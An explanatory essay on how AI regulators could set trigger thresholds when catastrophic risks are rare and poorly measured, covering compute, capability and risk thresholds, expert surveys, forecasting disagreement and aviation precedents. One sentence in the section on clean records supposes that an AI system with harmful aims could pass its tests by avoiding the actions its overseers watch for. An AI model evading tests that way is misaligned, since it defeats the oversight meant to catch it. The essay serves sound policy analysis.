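# Trigger thresholds for AI regulation when the risks are rare and poorly measured

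## What is a trigger threshold, and what can go wrong with one?

In regulation, a trigger is a rule that names a condition and the action that must follow once the condition holds. The threshold is the value at which the condition begins to hold. Flood warnings and limits on bacteria in drinking water work this way. Since 2023, AI companies and governments have written triggers for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both worry about harms such as an engineered epidemic or an AI system that escapes human control. These harms are so rare, or so new, that nobody can look up how often they happen. A trigger for them has to use either an estimate of the risk, which may be badly wrong, or a stand-in that is easier to measure.

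### The parts of a trigger

Aviation has had a rule for very rare disasters for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), under which the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The metric is the probability of failure, the threshold is one in a billion, and the time window is one hour of flight. The severity floor, meaning the smallest harm the rule covers, is the loss of the ability to fly on and land safely. The certification process sets the other two parts, which are who decides and what action is required. The manufacturer does the analysis, the FAA judges it, and the manufacturer must change a design that falls short before the FAA will certify it.

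The number in a threshold means little without the other parts, such as the time period. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, a risk of exactly one in a billion per hour comes to about three in a million per year. Nuclear regulators measure risk per reactor-year instead. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit companies' yearly planning, but add that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, in which case a 12-month window would miss it.

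What a threshold means also depends on which risks it covers. For rocket launches, US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. This raised the total allowed risk only slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million, although the number in the rule more than tripled.

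It is also difficult to decide which harms to attribute to an AI system. For harms that existed before language models, such as criminal attacks on computer networks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to measure the absolute increase that the system causes, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The size of the increase depends on the baseline, which might be a world without AI or one that already contains competitors' models. If each company also includes the models it expects from its rivals, every company can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

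Not every trigger has all six parts. The EU's AI Act places a general-purpose model in a class with "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The provider must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft and attack. This trigger has a metric, a threshold and an action, but no severity floor or time window, because it measures the amount of arithmetic rather than harm.

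### Three kinds of threshold

Risk is usually defined as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, but the two need not simply be multiplied. The Dutch nuclear regulator tolerates an accident that kills 10 people at a probability of up to 1 in 100,000 a year. For an accident that kills 100, the limit is a hundred times lower, at 1 in 10 million. In general, the yearly limit for 10 × N deaths is 10⁻⁵ divided by N². The regulator therefore accepts fewer expected deaths per year from large accidents than from small ones, based on a judgement about how much worse one large disaster is than many small ones.

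A *risk threshold* limits the probability of harm of a given severity. For AI, it might forbid any release that adds more than a stated number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack above a certain cost. A *capability threshold* is based on what a model can do, such as guide someone through acquiring a biological weapon. A *compute threshold* is based on the amount of computation used to train the model, as in the EU rule.

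Koessler and colleagues recommend a different use for each type of threshold. Compute is easy to measure, and a company can forecast it before training starts, but it is a very rough guide to danger. They would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that need closer scrutiny and some early precautions. Capabilities are more closely tied to harm, and testers can examine them directly, so they think capability thresholds should be the main trigger for extra safety measures, up to a pause in development. Risk thresholds would be the ideal basis for such decisions because they concern the harm itself, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to use alone. They would therefore let risk thresholds inform decisions and, above all, help set the capability thresholds.

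To set a capability threshold from a risk threshold, someone first decides how much risk is tolerable. Analysts then build a risk model of how a capability could lead to harm, and use it to find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. The choice of capability level therefore still depends on an uncertain risk estimate. Risk also depends on the number and skill of malicious actors and on how well society has prepared, so the same capability could be tolerable one year and intolerable the next. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies that set capability thresholds seemed mostly to consider whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, with little attention to how likely that was.

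The vocabulary for thresholds is not settled. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its 2023 policy for dangerous capabilities, used the term "risk thresholds" for limits on what a model can do.

### False alarms and missed detections

A trigger can fail by firing when the risk is acceptable (a false alarm) or by not firing when the risk is unacceptable (a missed detection). Koessler and colleagues write that either failure can happen because someone set the threshold in the wrong place or estimated the risk wrongly.

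Suppose that society will accept a catastrophe risk of up to 1 in 10,000 a year from any one AI model. Model A has a true risk of 1 in 100,000, which is acceptable. Model B has a true risk of 1 in 1,000, which is not. Nobody sees these true values. Assessors produce estimates that err equally often on the high side and the low side, and about two thirds of them land within a factor of ten of the truth. For these invented models, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the failure rates are:

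| The trigger fires at an estimate of | False alarm for model A | Missed detection for model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 16% | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 a year | 50% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 84% | 0.1% |

Lowering the threshold catches model B more reliably but also stops model A more often, because some estimates that used to pass are now above the threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other, while better measurement reduces both. If the typical measurement error shrank from a factor of ten to a factor of about three, the rule in the first row would misclassify each model only about 2% of the time.

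The second row includes a tenfold safety margin, the engineering term for a gap between the point where the rule requires action and the point where the danger becomes unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues want the margin to be larger when the harm would be more consequential and irreversible. That seems right, but it doesn't determine how large the margin should be. Somebody still has to decide how many harmless models may be delayed or abandoned to catch one dangerous model, and the answer depends on how useful the harmless ones would have been.

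The table also assumes honest errors. A company that wants to release its model has a reason to produce a low estimate, and scarce data make that easier. These errors all make missed detection more likely, so a regulator who treats them as random will set the margin too small.

### Bad luck and ignorance

Uncertainty about a rare event has two sources. One is chance variation, which further study can't remove. Hydrologists with a long enough flood record might know that a river has one serious flood per hundred years on average. Someone who buys a house beside it and plans to stay for 30 years would still have about a 26% chance of seeing at least one.

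Now put the house beside a river that nobody has measured. The true rate could be one flood in ten years or one in a thousand, and the chance over 30 years could then be anything from 96% down to 3%. This second kind of uncertainty is ignorance of the true rate, and records would shrink it. (Statisticians use the words "aleatory" for the first kind and "epistemic" for the second.)

Records reduce this uncertainty slowly when the event is rare. Suppose the previous owner lived there for 30 years without a flood. If the rate were one flood in ten years, the probability of that would be only 4%, so the buyer can more or less rule that rate out. At one in a hundred years the probability is 74%, and at one in a thousand it is 97%. The record therefore hardly helps the buyer tell the two lower rates apart, though one is ten times the other.

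AI catastrophes resemble the unmeasured river because their rate is unknown. Koessler and colleagues list the reasons: there is little data from past incidents, people poorly understand why AI systems fail, and knowledge is split between companies, which see what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on people who might misuse them. The writer of a trigger must therefore allow for errors in the assessors' estimate of the rate, as well as for the luck that affects even a risk with a known rate. A few years without a catastrophe do little to show that the estimate is right.

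### How thresholds entered AI policy

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a policy with capability thresholds by the time governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists these three companies among the signatories, along with Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai.

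In the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, AGORA archive copy), each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It also promised to explain how it chose the thresholds, check whether a model had crossed them, and monitor how close a model was to crossing them. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

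Compared with the aviation rule, this leaves most parts unspecified. The final action is firm, but companies may base the metric on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. The word "severe" has no number, and there is no time window. The company itself judges whether the remaining risk is low enough, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The text does limit the choice with one requirement, that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

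At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These included thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks, which Koessler and colleagues would call capability thresholds. Four more companies (Nvidia, Magic AI, MiniMax and 01.ai) joined the commitments in February 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. The original signatories had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit that month. In December 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The twelve did not include six of the original sixteen signatories, among them IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung.

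OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a meeting in Paris where people from the nuclear and aviation industries, AI developers and officials discussed how far those industries' methods would apply to AI. Some participants objected that frontier AI is new, changes constantly and has too many uses for anyone to set a figure like the FAA's. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. Discussion can therefore start before an industry is mature, though the example doesn't show how good the early numbers were. Participants also warned that a precise probability can hide a value judgement about how safe is safe enough.

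### What experts wanted in 2024

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest evidence on expert opinion in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 (43.8%) took part. The invitees were selected rather than randomly sampled. Of the participants who gave a country, 31.0% lived in the United States and 16.4% in the United Kingdom; 21.6% worked in the private sector. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any.

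The statement that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has exceeded a threshold had the highest mean score, 1.56. Support was also strong for thresholds that account for uncertainty, for example through safety margins (1.38). Support was much weaker for thresholds that are quantitative, or at least expressed as numerical ranges (0.62), and 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement. These answers are compatible, since an outsider can check whether a model completes a specified task even if the rule contains no probability. They suggest that experts cared more about whether a third party could test the condition than about whether it included a number.

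Participants agreed less on how to set the thresholds. For risk thresholds, they gave similar, mild support to three methods: expert opinion (0.63), borrowing from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). A fourth, inferring acceptable risk from the dangers people accept in daily life, such as driving, scored −0.02. For capability thresholds, they preferred using threat models (1.05), which trace how a capability could lead to harm, to deriving the thresholds from a risk threshold (0.54), the method Koessler and colleagues recommend. They rejected thresholds set solely by AI companies (−1.43) and, less firmly, those set solely by governments (−0.42).

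Participants disagreed most about whether some thresholds should use training compute. That statement had a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.97, the largest of any statement. A group divided evenly between "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" would have a standard deviation of 1. Private-sector participants leaned slightly against using compute to select models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the rest leaned in favour (0.79). The size of that gap is uncertain because there were so few private-sector participants.

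Experts also hesitated over how binding a risk threshold should be. They largely agreed that a company that exceeds one should examine the model further before release (mean score 1.49). The mean score was 0.00 on whether risk estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment.

Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool, or for which problems. They acknowledge that the survey may therefore have implied that thresholds are desirable, and that the questions on compute and capabilities may have steered participants towards properties of models. The high scores for verifiability therefore show what experts want from a threshold if there is to be one. Some participants still questioned the whole approach because measurement is difficult. In a parallel public consultation with 45 participants and open questions, one respondent objected to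 risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

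## How uncertain are estimates of rare AI catastrophes?

A short calculation shows just how little a few years without an AI catastrophe can prove.

### What a clean record proves

Analysts usually estimate how often something happens by dividing the number of events by the length of the record. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for catastrophes that have already happened. It calculates the variance, a measure of how far off the estimate might be, by dividing the estimated rate by the length of the record. With no events, the estimated rate and variance are both zero, so an analyst who relied on them would be certain that the catastrophe never happens.

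A record with no disasters can still limit how high the disaster rate could plausibly be. Suppose that each trial has the same chance p of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely, so the highest value they can't rule out solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

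If 50 frontier models had each been in use for a year without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate would be 6% per model per year. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 model-years without a catastrophe, and showing that it is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million.

Counting in smaller units doesn't help. A billion conversations without a catastrophe would lower the bound to three in a billion per conversation, but that still allows an average of three catastrophes in the next billion conversations. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that.

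Even the 3/n bound assumes that p stays the same and that the trials are independent, and neither assumption fits AI well. Companies keep replacing their models. An older model may have a clean record because it was too weak to help anyone build a weapon, so its record tells us little about its successor. Trials may not be independent because copies of one model tend to fail in the same way. If a tester runs three million trials, but in batches of 1,000 that always succeed or fail together, there are only 3,000 independent trials. The bound is then one in a thousand instead of one in a million.

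Carpenter and colleagues mention two more ways independence can fail. Attacks may come in clusters after somebody discovers a new method, so data from a quiet period are of little use for predicting the next busy one. An AI system with harmful aims might also pass its tests by avoiding the actions its overseers are ready to detect and choosing ones they have not imagined.

### When the reasoning may be wrong

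Aircraft manufacturers estimate how often each part fails and calculate how the failures could combine. This lets them reach a figure like one in a billion per flight hour without flying a new aircraft for three billion hours before certification. The estimate can be far below 3/n, as long as the reasoning is right.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what a reader should believe after an expert report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the report's argument being sound. The report gives P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The reader wants P(X), which also has to cover the case where the argument is flawed:

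P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument looks solid, and the reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand and the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw also at one in a thousand. The first term is then just under 10⁻⁹, and the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would change very little.

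The result depends heavily on the two numbers that the reader had to supply. These are the totals for other choices, always starting from a report that says one in a billion:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Catastrophe 1 in 100 if flawed | Catastrophe 1 in 1,000 if flawed | Catastrophe 1 in a million if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 90 million |
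| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 900 million |

Ord and colleagues cite some evidence on how often arguments are flawed. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound because many errors never lead to a retraction. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though the arithmetic was simple and lives depended on it. The model or the underlying theory can also be wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

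No comparable evidence exists for the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give it. Their case study is a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Some physicists had wondered whether the collider could create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same form. The analysis used an argument of about 30 steps and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

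The collider's safety case did contain a flaw. It relied on natural cosmic rays causing similar collisions all the time without destroying the Earth. But nobody survives to observe their own planet's destruction, so survivors would see the same record even if such disasters were common. (Inferring a low risk of human extinction from our survival so far has the same problem, though it matters much less for smaller catastrophes.) Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound on the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. The example supports a fairly high P(not A), because experts missed an important flaw for years, but it does little to support a high P(X | not A), because correcting the flaw revealed no danger.

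Extra uncertainty could raise or lower a middling probability, but it pushes up an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues argue that something can still be safe enough even though every argument might be flawed, because a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all the support fails at once. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider, for instance, argued that any black holes would evaporate. They added that any that did not evaporate would be unable to shed their charge, and then used the survival of dense stars to rule out any that would consume the Earth quickly.

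*Probing the Improbable* accepts that its own argument might be mistaken. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should accept the report's one-in-a-billion estimate, the combined estimate would be about one in 10 million.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to courts, which may have to judge the danger of an experiment from a tiny estimated probability. It gives the example of a particle physicist who cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. A judge has far more reason to worry about a mistake in such a calculation than about the event whose probability it estimates.

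For AI, the possibility that the reasoning behind an estimate is wrong matters most when the estimated risk is tiny. A company that puts the chance of its model causing a catastrophe at one in a billion is also implicitly claiming that its threat models, tests and assumptions about users are almost certainly right. By contrast, a small chance of error barely changes a forecast of 3%. Most published forecasts of AI catastrophe are closer to 3% than to one in a billion, and their main problem is that forecasters disagree.

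### How far forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had months to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss these results in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

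Superforecasters and experts disagreed more about extinction than about lesser disasters, at least for biological risks. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen at 0.8%, and the median biorisk expert put it at 3%, about four times as high. For extinction from an engineered pathogen, the medians were 0.01% and 1%, a factor of 100 apart.

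The wording of the question can make an even larger difference. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* quotes a test the Institute ran on 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the Institute showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before asking them to complete "1-in-X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Experts might give steadier answers than these members of the public. But the follow-up changed both the format and the examples, and people who write forecasting questions have to choose both.

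titotal, a blogger, also explains why even careful people end up so far apart. A probability has no natural lower limit, so nothing stops a low guess from being far too low. Forecasters often multiply the probabilities of several steps, and the errors multiply too: six steps that are each three times too high give an answer about 700 times too high. Nor does having plenty of data solve the problem. Researchers have fitted a curve to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. If one extends the curve to the whole human population, the chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years comes out at 3 in a billion. A slight downward bend in the curve, far beyond the existing data, would make it a thousand times lower or more.

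Biological risk from AI is the best-studied case, and forecasters have been asked questions about it that are closer to what a trigger would need. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Anyone who holds both views must think AI has at most a 20% chance of reaching that level in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

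That fits most participants' expectation that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. But when the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model, they found that it had already done so by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the risk was now five times their baseline of 0.3%. Participants were more hopeful about safeguards. In a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

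The 2026 update compared forecasts with an experiment. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them had internet access, and a randomly chosen half also had language models from the summer of 2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. The median predictions were 12% without language models and 27% with them, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists overestimated the most, with medians of 30% and 40%. The actual figures represent only five and four people, out of about 76 in each group, so the trial can't rule out a moderate effect.

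The same 77 forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, that leads to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The last column shows the range of the middle half of the answers.

| Question | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | AI experts, 2022 | 3% | 0.25% to 12% |
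| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | near 0% to 1% |
| Human-caused outbreak in 2028 | All 77 forecasters | 0.3% | 0.005% to 1% |
| Human-caused outbreak in 2028 | The 15 best at predicting the trial | 0.18% | 0.01% to 0.725% |

In the middle half of the estimates of the outbreak risk, the highest is 200 times the lowest. The 15 forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately still differed by a factor of about 70. When 65 of the participants learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range narrowed considerably. Participants had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so some of the convergence may be imitation.

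Both studies had a median of 0.3%, but this agreement isn't reassuring, because the second group made its forecasts after o3 had matched the virologists, which was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The participants and the exact question differed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Some of the second group may also have known the earlier figure and started from it. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents a separate model, built from capability data, in which the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, but the experts and superforecasters who reviewed it were highly uncertain.

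Comparing medians also leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts for ranges as well as best guesses on many questions about AI progress. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Even if a regulator knew which expert to trust, much of the uncertainty would remain. The panel's ninth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, later included questions about an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and separately about one that AI directly causes.

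### Should policy use these numbers at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They argue that governments owe people an explanation for restricting their freedom, and that forecasters can justify a probability only with past cases, a theory, or a good track record.

Insurers can estimate a driver's risk because they have records of many similar drivers. Human extinction from AI has no such reference class. The candidates that people propose, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts, which nobody has seen, by using physics to extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. For AI, the unknowns are technical progress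 and how governments respond, and no tested theory covers either.

The remaining test is a forecaster's track record, which Narayanan and Kapoor examine with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too, but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, and only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that for F to have a 95% chance of the better score, each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

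This goes too far, because F and G forecast different events in that set-up, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about a hundred thousand questions are enough to tell them apart. If all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand are enough. The 3/n bound leads to a similar conclusion, since somebody who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated dangers, none of which happens, has probably been guessing too high. Tests of this kind cannot check a forecast of one in a million. Skill at forecasting small everyday risks also may not carry over to AI, so the lack of a reference class is the stronger objection.

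Defenders of forecasting reply that officials can't avoid estimating the risk. Calling it "negligible" is also an estimate, in a word that people interpret differently. Governments already have to judge the likelihood of nuclear escalation, which also has hardly any precedents. A series of forecasts can also be useful even when each forecast is doubtful, because it shows how opinion responds to news. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion.

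The reply is right that vague words don't remove the uncertainty, but the Ukraine example is less convincing. Forecasters could watch troops gather and learn within months whether they were right, whereas they can't check an extinction forecast for 2100 in this way.

Uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject such restrictions and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They add that restrictions would probably increase the risk, a claim they promise to argue for in a later essay. A reader commenting on their current essay asks how they can know this if forecasts are so unreliable, and whether policies should also work if the risk is high. Their claim is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation, and it lacks a reference class just as the forecasts they reject do.

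Their more consistent argument is that the burden of proof falls on people who want to limit others' freedom, who must justify their numbers. They therefore examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk, but not why forecasters might underestimate it. This political principle is reasonable for many laws, but adopting it means deciding in advance which mistake is worse. Someone who thinks a missed catastrophe is much worse than a delayed product will put the burden on the developer instead, as regulators do with aircraft and medicines.

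Another reader argues that risk estimates depend on what response forecasters assume, which matters for any trigger. If forecasters expect governments to step in before things go badly wrong, their estimates will be low, and a government that relaxes because of those estimates removes the reason they were low. For an asteroid, forecasters can estimate the risk if nobody tries to deflect it. "No action" is harder to define for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, if only to sell them.

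The evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor on the narrow question of absolute probabilities. If a law set the limit for the outbreak risk at 0.1% a year, a quarter of the 77 forecasters would put the risk at a twentieth of the limit or less, and another quarter would put it at ten times the limit or more. Forecasters agree more about what would raise the risk. In the study by Parry and colleagues, every group gave higher estimates when asked to assume that language models helped novices more in a future trial. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7% on the assumption that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without. These answers are still opinions, but they give regulators a reason to watch how much language models help novices, which can be measured in a trial.

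### Risks that nobody has listed

All these forecasts start with an event that someone has already described, such as an epidemic or human extinction. Carpenter and colleagues are concerned with events that nobody has described yet. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts can't assign a probability to an event in the third group. Carpenter and colleagues also warn against what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

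Their proposal, "dark speculation", is to keep extending the list systematically. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. The agency combines these figures with those for earlier stories and real events, publishes the result and starts on the next story.

American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specifies the amount of explosive, the wind direction and the neighbourhoods affected, and insurers must estimate their losses. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version in which a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway.

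In one mathematical model, the expected yearly loss from a type of catastrophe is its frequency multiplied by its average damage. An analyst who doesn't speculate notices each imagined catastrophe only with probability π, and therefore underestimates the loss by an average share of 1 − π. If a scenario has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause $100 billion in damage, the expected loss is $100 million a year, and an analyst with a π of one half would miss $50 million of it on average.

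Writing stories about disasters could also frighten people into overreacting, so Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters, who can read a vivid story and still give it a probability close to zero. They also consider the case where the underwriters are anxious too, and one exaggerated estimate pushes the total past a "red line" at which a regulator would delay or ban the technology. False alarms like this are more likely in the early rounds, when there are few other scenarios to dilute the exaggerated one.

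The underwriters' probabilities are the weak point. The model allows for errors in their damage estimates but assumes that these average out to zero, and it offers no way to check estimated frequencies for events that have never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore still applies in full. The terrorism exercise can't answer it, because insurers in that exercise mainly estimate how much an attack would cost, which is the easier half of the problem. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that writers may favour dramatic or familiar scenarios, that malicious people might learn from published stories, and that an analyst who has worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about the ones still missing. They say the best test would be to try the full procedure on AI, which nobody has yet done.

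The stories may prove more useful than the probabilities, because a sufficiently detailed story includes a step where someone could have prevented the disaster. In the subway example, a certain kind of request to an AI model could prompt security agencies to check laboratories for the necessary materials. Such a rule needs an observable condition, but it can work even if the underwriters' probability is wrong.

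## Can a single probability work as a trigger?

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour came from rough arithmetic. In the 1960s, the British regulators certifying Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They concluded that the risk from all such faults together should stay below one in 10 million per hour. Checking that total meant analysing every possible fault, which proved impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the allowed risk, one in a billion. This history appears in the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the 1988 guidance and kept the figure.

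### Why the figure works for aircraft

Engineers can't observe an aircraft for a billion hours, but they can estimate its risk of failure from how often its parts fail. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, either of which is enough to land safely, and each fails on average once in 100,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 such aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have about 60 computer failures a year, which is enough to measure the rate. If the two computers fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, well below the limit.

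The calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. If just 1% of computer failures had a cause that also disabled the other computer, such as a shared software fault, the chance of losing both would be about one in 10 million per hour, 100 times the limit. The Federal Aviation Administration therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. It exempts failures that any experienced person would agree simply would not happen, but a manufacturer may not use a probability calculation to show that a failure qualifies.

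The regulation itself requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects one during the working life of all aircraft of that type. The Federal Aviation Administration uses one in a billion as a guide to what those words mean, rather than as a strict limit. Because data on parts are rarely precise, an estimate of three in a billion can still count as close enough. But an estimate below one in a billion is not sufficient if experience suggests that the failure can happen. A manufacturer that can't validate an important assumption must build extra caution into the design or the analysis, or show that the conclusion holds across the whole range of uncertainty.

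Aviation regulators also leave out probabilities where they can't estimate them. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. It exempts some cabin evacuation equipment from the probability rules because an evacuation can happen in too many different ways, and asks for specific design features or reliability tests instead.

These exceptions matter for AI because many of the feared disasters depend on human decisions, such as a terrorist's choice to build a weapon, which are at least as hard to quantify as a pilot's mistakes. A language model also has no list of parts with known failure rates. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of frontier models, says in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that aviation has empirical data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail, while AI has much less of either.

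So the aviation figure is a poor precedent for a law that uses one number alone to decide whether a company may release a model. The number is only one of several tests for aircraft, and the ban on catastrophic single failures applies whatever the estimate is.

### How much risk do regulators accept?

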